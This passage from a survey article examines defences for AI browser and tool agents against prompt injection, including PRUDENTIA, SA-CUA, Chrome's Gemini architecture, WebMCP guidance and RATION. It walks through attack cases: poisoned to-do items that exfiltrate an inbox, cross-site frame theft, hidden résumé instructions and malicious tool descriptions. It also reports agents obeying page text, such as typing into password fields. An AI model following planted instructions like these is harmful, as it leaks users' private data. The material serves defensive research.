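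On the browser benchmark WASP, no attack succeeded against PRUDENTIA, and it needed no approvals with any of four models. Attacks diverted the basic agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and site, and that agent needed an average of 1.00 to 3.65 approvals per task. PRUDENTIA also completed more tasks than the basic agent in seven of the eight combinations of model and site, because the injected text no longer interfered with the planner. In the eighth, both completed the same number.

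This result is less impressive than it looks because WASP doesn't test PRUDENTIA's main addition in the browser. WASP has only two kinds of benign task, posting a comment and upvoting a post, and neither is data-dependent. The planner therefore never has to open hidden text, so it never has to choose between endorsement and approval. Kolluri and colleagues say FIDES would perform much the same.

### Do users approve the right actions?

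The two measures count approvals in runs without attacks and assume that the user says yes. The claim that no attack succeeds on AgentDojo also assumes that a person would notice and stop any action that came from an injection. Zverev and colleagues likewise assume an ideal user who can tell harmless requests from unsafe ones, but real people are considerably worse at this.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people who don't work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. One group had to approve or refuse each action. They approved 96 of the 238 unrequested actions they saw (40.3%). Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Almost everyone accepted an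 unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, and excluding that call lowers the rate to 32%.

The other groups saw fewer prompts but were no stricter. In one group, a model let eight actions run and sent ten to the user for approval, including all seven unrequested ones. Participants approved the unrequested ones 46.1% of the time. In another group, participants first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

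Yan added some participants to the rule-setting group without random assignment, and that group saw prompts only where its own rules called for them, so the groups aren't strictly comparable. Participants also had nothing real at stake. Still, the study doesn't support the hope that people will judge each prompt more carefully just because they see fewer.

The information shown in the prompt seems to matter more. A single action can look harmless when the harm lies in earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An injection makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look right, so the user has no way to see the problem from the request.

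They gave 80 volunteers 12 decisions each, half of them unsafe, with one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The same, with the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
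| The same facts, with the combined consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information clearly helped, but the benefit of stating the consequence is less certain. Compared with showing the full log, the adjusted difference could plausibly be anywhere from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, in a short session where half of all requests were unsafe. They would probably be less alert in ordinary use, where nearly every request is harmless. The prompt also depends on software to identify the consequence. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations.

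The better prompts took about twice as long to answer as the short description. This is a good argument for systems like PRUDENTIA, since a user can spend half a minute on one prompt but is unlikely to do so for each of fifty. Fewer false alarms also make an attack easier to notice. In 39 of 45 attack runs where the injection reached the model, the first approval request from *Flowsh* concerned the attack, so the user wouldn't have had to click through harmless requests first, though they would still have had to refuse that one.

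### Endorsing a poisoned document

Endorsement makes a single mistake more harmful. Suppose an attacker has added an eleventh item to the to-do list, telling the agent to send the user's inbox to a stranger. If the user approves each action separately, one of the eleven prompts concerns an email to an unknown address. If the user endorses the whole list, the planner treats the eleventh item as trusted text, and the software sends the inbox without asking again.

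Once the user endorses the poisoned list, the labels no longer protect private data either, because, as in FIDES, a trusted context is enough to allow a tool that only sends data out. The context also stays trusted after the list is finished, so the planted text can influence later, unrelated actions. The formal guarantee still holds, but only because the attacker's text now counts as the user's own.

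Kolluri and colleagues did not test whether people would spot such an item. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence from 303 people who worked with agents that attackers had compromised through planted content, memory or tools. In one scenario, a hidden note in a résumé biased the agent's advice on whom to hire. Only 8.6% of participants noticed an attack, and 2.7% identified it correctly. Nobody had asked them to vet a particular document first, so an endorsement prompt might do better. But the study also found that good warnings interrupt the user and are easy to verify, and verifying a long document takes effort. If the prompt displays the document as a person would normally see it, the user could also miss hidden text.

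Code triggers PRUDENTIA's prompts, so attackers can't prevent them from appearing, but attackers may be able to influence what the prompts show. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of the prompts to future work and suggest displaying the labels and the origin of the data. One endorsement is probably a better use of the user's attention than ten approvals when the data is a short email from a colleague, but endorsing a long page that strangers can edit is risky.

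*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* takes the person out of endorsement and narrows what the agent can endorse. Its system, SA-CUA, follows the principle that a value must not influence the check it has to pass. If the user wants a Python package that prints coloured text, and the agent finds the name "termcolor" in a forum post, the check works like this:

1. The quarantined model extracts the name, and the software hides it from the planner.
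2. The planner states which name it expects, using only the user's request and what it already knows.
3. Ordinary code compares the two names. If they match, the value becomes trusted.

An attacker can make the comparison fail but can't argue for a different package. Other checks use the user's contact book or an approved website instead of the planner's knowledge. The checks are only as reliable as these sources, and the researchers treat GitHub as one of them even though strangers can publish there.

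They tested SA-CUA on 78 tasks where an attacker had swapped the right value for a plausible wrong one, such as a lookalike email address. With Qwen3.8-27B, attacks on an undefended agent succeeded at least once in three runs on 43.6% of the tasks, while attacks on SA-CUA never succeeded. The two agents completed about the same share of tasks, 53.4% and 50.9%. On a separate set of 99 ordinary browser tasks without attacks, however, SA-CUA completed 50.5% and the undefended agent 90.9%, partly because some tasks depend on information that no trusted source can confirm. For example, a request to buy a laptop that meets some condition may depend on the seller's own description. SA-CUA also refuses to endorse free text, so it can't accept the to-do list. It asks the user to make such requests more specific before it starts.

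## How designers combine firm limits and judgement

SA-CUA completed barely half of its ordinary browser tasks, which would probably be too few for a browser sold to the public. Companies that build agents into browsers therefore enforce a few limits in code and rely on models and the user for the rest. The limits mostly restrict which sites an agent can reach, because browsers already keep sites apart and an agent can undo that separation.

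### An agent that reads across sites

The same-origin policy is the browser rule that content from one origin cannot read or change content from another. If a user has their bank open in one tab and an attacker's site in another, the attacker's page cannot read the balance. The rule also separates a page from the frames within it, which are areas that show content from another site, such as an advertisement.

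An agent working for the user may see data from sites that the browser's same-origin policy keeps apart. If text planted on one site leads the agent to copy something from another, the policy doesn't stop it, because the agent is acting with the user's access. The separation between the two sites then depends on how well the model resists prompt injection.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browser agents for this weakness at the University of Washington in January and February 2026. They built a page stating that an invented woman called Alice likes cats, and embedded a frame from a different site stating that she likes horses. They asked each agent which animals Alice likes. If the answer included horses, the agent had read across the boundary between the two sites. They used other pages to test open tabs, password fields and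 whether the agent would follow a page's instruction to type something. They counted a behaviour if it occurred even once, and repeated failed attempts at least three times.

| Agent | Reads frames from other sites | Reads other sites' tabs | Types when the user asks | Types when the page asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Through chat memory | With permission | With permission |
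| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

Four agents could both read another site's frame and type into a page, the two abilities an attacker needs to steal data. The researchers completed such a theft only against Atlas in Agent Mode, where a page could take text from a frame and a frame could take text from the page around it. Theft by a frame is more worrying, because sites with private data often refuse to appear inside someone else's page, but many of them display other companies' advertisements.

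Roesner and Kohlbrenner found the preconditions for injection in Chrome, Claude and Comet, but no injection that worked. They weren't trying to write a sophisticated one, and in the test behind the table's last column, the user had asked the agent to do what the page said. A "no" in that column is therefore weak evidence of security, and the "yes" for Atlas is not quite an injection. The tests also couldn't always show whether an agent was unable to do something or its model had declined to do it.

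Some of the risks go beyond frames. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome could read passwords that the page displayed as dots. Claude for Chrome could also run its own code inside any page or frame. Atlas, Gemini and Comet drew on earlier chats about other sites, so even without an injection, they might later answer a question about the user's bank with a false phone number from a phishing page.

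The researchers notified every vendor more than 60 days before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful replies. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a full end-to-end prompt injection, and Anthropic, Perplexity and Firefox had not replied by publication. OpenAI is right about the evidence, but the study examined what happens once an injection succeeds. A better model makes successful injections rarer without changing what happens after one. Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend that people avoid these browsers for now.

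The agents with the best results were also the least capable. Firefox's agent receives only the text of the main page, and only when the user clicks a button to summarise it, so it couldn't do a task such as filling a shopping cart.

### An outer and an inner envelope

An agent that shops, books and pays needs to work on several sites, so the old boundary cannot stay where it was. In November 2025, browser engineers and others discussed alternatives at a meeting of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards. The draft minutes, *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model* (W3C, 2025), record a proposal with two layers. A deterministic "outer envelope" would fix which sites the agent may act on for a given request, and where it may paste data or use saved passwords and cards. An "inner envelope" would cover the actions the outer one still allows. The participant who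 proposed this thought model-level defences might be good enough there in many cases, but also hoped to find firmer ones.

Another participant objected that an agent can do plenty of harm within any set of limits. A user might set a maximum price, and a site could still steer the agent to a product that costs slightly more than it should. Marketing does this to people too, but people differ in what persuades them. Millions of users may share one agent, so a trick that works on it affects them all. The proposer agreed, but considered overpaying much less alarming than a shop, or a stranger commenting on the shop's page, gaining access to the user's email.

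Several people wanted websites to mark sensitive or untrusted content. But sites have their own interests. A publisher that doesn't want agents reading its articles could mark all its articles as untrusted and all its advertisements as trusted. A shop could hide the real price from agents behind a warning label and show them a higher price. SPIDES avoids part of this problem by accepting labels only from sites the user trusts.

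One participant called confirmation fatigue the biggest problem with keeping a person in the loop. Another suggested asking once, at the start of a task, which accounts the agent may use, and treating the agent as logged out everywhere else. The minutes record a discussion, not the consortium's position, but the two envelopes are a good description of what Google published a month later.

### A T-shirt order in Chrome

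In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) describes the design for Gemini, the agent in Google's browser. Its outer limit is set by two lists of origins for each task. The agent can read content from read-only origins, and can also click and type on read-writable ones. An agent that collects ingredients from a recipe site and orders them from a supermarket would need only read access to the recipe site. The agent can send what it has read only to read-writable origins.

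The post uses T-shirt shopping as an example. With every layer in place, the task would go roughly like this:

1. The planner proposes to open a clothing shop. A model that sees no web content decides whether the shop's origin is relevant to the task (heuristic). Chrome then enforces the resulting lists (deterministic).
2. If the planner wrote the web address itself, Chrome checks that it is a known, public address (deterministic). Otherwise a hijacked planner could hide private data in an address, as in Dongol's example with Alice's account number.
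3. The page loads. Chrome withholds frames from unlisted origins, such as banner advertisements, so the model never sees them (deterministic, given the lists).
4. A classifier scans the page for injections while the planner works, and prevents actions based on text it identifies as an attack (heuristic).
5. The planner proposes to add a T-shirt to the cart. Google has trained it on known attacks, and marks page content so that it gives priority to the user's instructions (heuristic).
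6. The User Alignment Critic, a separate Gemini model, decides whether this action serves the user's goal (heuristic). If it rejects the action, the planner gets feedback and tries again. After repeated failures, the planner can hand the task back to the user.
7. If the shop requires an account, Chrome asks the user before signing in with Google Password Manager. The model has no direct access to the stored passwords, so text on a page can't make it reveal them.
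8. At the payment page, the agent stops and asks the user to complete the purchase. Parker writes that the agent "will try to pause" before purchases, messages and other consequential actions, so this step partly depends on recognising them (heuristic).

If the task had led to a bank or a site with medical information, Chrome would have asked the user before opening it. This deterministic check uses a fixed list of sensitive sites.

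Chrome lets its planner read the page and isolates the critic, the model that checks the planner, whereas quarantined-model designs isolate the model that reads untrusted text. Chrome's planner can therefore react to things it did not plan for, such as a sold-out size. However, Chrome gives up control-flow integrity, so an injection can add a step, which the critic then has to reject.

### A boundary that a model draws

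Deterministic code enforces Chrome's lists of origins, but a model decides which origins go on them. If the model wrongly classifies the user's webmail as relevant to buying a T-shirt, Chrome will enforce a list that includes the webmail. ceLLMate has the same weakness because a model selects its permissions. However, ceLLMate shows the selected permissions to the user and then keeps them fixed, while Chrome can add origins during the task. This makes Chrome better at data-dependent tasks but gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

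The model that decides on new origins doesn't read web pages, so an attacker could influence it only indirectly, through the planner, which has read the attacker's text and proposes the origins. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found it unclear how Chrome determines relevance and how well that decision withstands malicious input.

The critic has a related problem because it sees only metadata about each action. This protects it from planted text but gives it little information about what the action will do. A click on "Add to cart" appears to serve the user's goal whether the cart receives the T-shirt the user wanted or a worse one that a fake review recommended. More context would help the critic catch such a swap but would also give an attacker a place to plant text. The post says the critic sees no "unfiltered" untrusted content, which leaves open whether it sees some filtered text from the page.

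Origin lists also can't stop an attack that stays on a permitted site, as COBRA's tests on WASP showed. Chrome relies on its other layers against such attacks, and all of them are heuristic except the confirmations triggered by fixed rules.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the combination works. Google runs automated attacks against the agent and uses their success rate to guide its engineers, but Google's post doesn't report that rate or how often the defences interrupt tasks. Google offers researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a breach of the security boundaries.

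### What has changed since December 2025

Chrome's first version of the design kept only the list of read-writable origins, and Google planned to tune the system "to reduce unnecessary friction while improving security". In the Washington tests a few weeks later, Gemini read frames from other sites. This is consistent with a partial version, since the full design would withhold those frames unless they were judged relevant.

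Google launched the agent, auto browse, on 28 January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026). Google's announcement, *The new era of browsing*, describes an agent that identifies the items in a photo, searches for similar ones and adds them to a cart while staying within a budget. The December design does not mention any code that checks the cart's total, like ceLLMate's rule for a 50-dollar cart. Staying within the budget may therefore depend on the models and on the user checking the total before paying.

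*Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), a later account of the design from August, describes the same main layers. It lists signing a contract, making a financial transaction and sending a mass email as points where the agent stops for approval. Chrome's history now marks pages that the agent opened in the background. Employers also get a firmer limit, since an agent can't access or export data unless the employee is authorised to do so. The post repeats that Chrome restricts the agent to relevant origins but doesn't mention the read-only list, so it is unclear whether Google has added it.

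The agent has since reached many more people. *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades* (Sood, 2026) reports that paying subscribers in the United States got the agent on their phones in August. *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that subscribers in India got it on computers and phones in October. Google kept the confirmations for sensitive actions in both releases.

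In November, Google engineers proposed limits for other agents that control a browser from outside. Many of these agents use automation protocols designed for testing websites. One such protocol, WebDriver BiDi, gives the connected program complete trust and almost unlimited control. Europa Press' *Google propone un sistema de permisos en Chrome para restringir las acciones* (2026) describes a "restricted session", in which an agent starts with only default permissions and must request any others. An access list would specify which sites the agent can visit, which commands it can send and which events it can receive, for the whole browser or for particular tabs. The browser could show which tabs an agent is operating, and the user could revoke permissions, pause the session or stop the agent.

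This would set a deterministic outer limit on what the agent can do, one that works across browsers and doesn't depend on the agent's developer. But the proposal is at an early stage, and it still has the problem of the semantic gap, because permission to click on a page covers delete buttons as well as ordinary ones.

### Blocking, asking and trusting the model

Other companies divide decisions differently between code, the user and the model. For example, Chrome asks the user before its agent opens a bank's site. Anthropic blocks Claude for Chrome from sensitive sites such as banks, as Roesner and Kohlbrenner report from its safety guidance. People approve requests readily, and the block protects against mistaken approvals, but it also prevents Claude from helping with a transfer the user wants.

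Elsewhere, Claude for Chrome relies more on the user. It can ask the user to confirm its plans, or the user can select "Act without asking", as the researchers did for their tests. Anthropic warns that this setting is "HIGH RISK" and lets Claude take most actions on the internet. The model still often asked before following instructions on a page, but the setting didn't require it to, and a different attack might not prompt it to ask.

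OpenAI's Atlas separates reading from acting. In its ordinary mode, it asks permission to switch to Agent Mode before typing anything. The user also chooses whether Agent Mode may use their logged-in accounts or sees only the public version of each site. Keeping the agent logged out firmly limits what it can leak or change, but it also rules out most tasks that involve the user's own data. Once the agent is logged in, much depends on the model's judgement. In Agent Mode, Atlas typed the text that a test page requested, even into a password field.

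Perplexity's Comet refused to follow the page's instructions or to enter passwords, even when the user asked it to enter them. At least the first refusal came from the model's training. Brave's Leo read other tabs only with permission and took no actions on pages, so an injection could mislead the user but could not make Leo click anything. These observations date from early 2026, and the vendors may have changed their agents since then. Chrome's agent gained the ability to type during the study.

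### Tools that websites write

Websites could narrow the semantic gap by offering agents named functions, as Piet and colleagues wanted. Google (2026) is testing WebMCP, a proposed standard for such functions, in a trial that starts with Chrome 149. But WebMCP also lets every website write text that the agent reads as a description of its tools.

In June, Google (2026) published security guidance for developers whose agents use WebMCP. It warns that a malicious site can hide instructions in the names, parameters or descriptions of its tools, and that a legitimate site's tools can return comments or other third-party text containing malicious instructions.

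The deterministic measures it recommends are confirmations, limits on origins and a maximum length for tool results. An agent should reject any result over the maximum, because long untrusted text leaves more room for sophisticated attacks and can push important information out of the model's context. Short injections would still get through. Developers should also assume that a tool changes something, and so needs confirmation, unless its description or a "read-only" tag clearly indicates otherwise. The site writes both the description and the tag, so a malicious site could mislabel a tool to avoid confirmation.

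Sites can also tag tools whose results may contain untrusted content. The guidance lists checking for this tag as a deterministic measure, but the agent's developer implements it by telling the model about the tag in its instructions. This does not guarantee that the model will treat the content with suspicion.

The guidance compares two ways of marking untrusted text, delimiters and Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. An attacker can't break out of the encoding by imitating a delimiter. Base64 uses about 33% more tokens, and Google considers it suitable for high-risk uses. This overstates the protection, because the model still has to decode the text to use it and may then follow instructions in it. The guidance also includes classifiers and a critic like Chrome's as further layers.

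### Limits on how much an agent does

All these systems judge actions mostly one at a time, and a series of permitted actions can still do harm. For example, an injection might make an agent restart a service over and over. Each restart passes because the user authorised the agent to restart the service, but together they keep it offline. In *RATION*, Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) propose limits on the whole task. Several of them work at Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser, but they tested RATION on tool-calling agents, not on a browser.

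Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's request and extracts explicit limits. These can be permitted values (such as an email recipient), a maximum for each action (such as 200 dollars per transfer), or a total for the task (such as three emails). A total serves the same purpose as ceLLMate's count of orders.

The model also assigns the request to a category of similar tasks. Each category has a list of allowed tools and thresholds for the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change something or contact someone, and the number of tokens used. RATION sets the thresholds using records of earlier runs without attacks. By default, each is the level that 95% of those runs stayed below. RATION estimates risk by treating unusually high activity as a warning sign, not by calculating a probability of harm.

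Ordinary code then checks every call and blocks any that break an explicit limit or use an unlisted tool. If a call would exceed a threshold, the code holds it and prompts the agent to reread the user's request and reconsider. The threshold then rises by half. With a threshold of 8 changes, the agent would get reminders as it passed 8, 12 and 18, but it could continue if it repeated the call each time. The thresholds therefore trigger deterministically, but whether they stop an attack depends on the model's judgement.

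The table gives the results with GPT-5.4 on DTap and the older GPT-4.1 on the other three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, RATION | Tasks completed without attacks, no defence | Tasks completed without attacks, RATION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% | 16.5% | 80.7% | 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% | 1.4% | 68.3% | 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% | 0.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |
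| ASB | 46.8% | 0.0% | 77.8% | 80.0% |

The AgentDyn result stands out because most firm defences fail when plans change, as they do in that benchmark. In the same tests, with no attacks, DRIFT completed 36.7% of tasks, Progent 6.7% and CaMeL none. On DTap, 16.5% of attacks still succeeded, which is far from a guarantee. Tool Filter reduced that rate to 11.2% but completed only 29.0% of tasks.

Most of the protection comes from the user's own words. On AgentDyn, limits on single actions cut attack success from 53.7% to 22.4%. It fell to 9.1% after adding limits on totals, then to 5.9% with the list of tools and 1.4% with the thresholds. The thresholds also lowered the share of tasks completed under attack from 63.6% to 57.3%. When Du and colleagues repeated this analysis on part of DTap, the thresholds didn't reduce attack success.

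The thresholds may be more useful against an agent's own mistakes. In 12 test tasks, the address the user had given returned a "not found" error. Without a defence, the agent did something unsafe in 83.3% of the runs, mostly by searching through parts of the site that the user hadn't mentioned. RATION reduced that rate to zero, and DRIFT, the best of the other defences tested, reduced it to 25.0%.

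RATION needs records that resemble the new task. In the main tests, they came from other tasks in the same benchmark, which is about the closest match a developer could get. When the researchers used runs of invented requests instead, attack success hardly changed, but the share of ASB's tasks completed without attacks fell from 80.0% to 48.3%. A product could ask the user whenever the agent exceeds a threshold. About one harmless run in twenty would exceed each threshold set at the 95th percentile, so the choice of percentile also determines how often the user gets a prompt.

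Du and colleagues note that rules can check little when a tool accepts free-form commands. Browser agents have the same problem with clicks, because an allowed-tools list that contains "click" permits nearly everything. WebMCP would help by giving actions names, but it would also weaken RATION's assumption that tool descriptions can be trusted. In the researchers' tests, attacks that adapted to RATION over up to 200 attempts per task succeeded in up to 15.7% of cases in one part of DTap. All the successful adaptive attacks involved altered tool descriptions, and restoring the descriptions from a trusted copy cut the rate to 1.2%. With WebMCP, each site writes its own descriptions, so an agent visiting an unfamiliar shop may have no trusted copy to restore.
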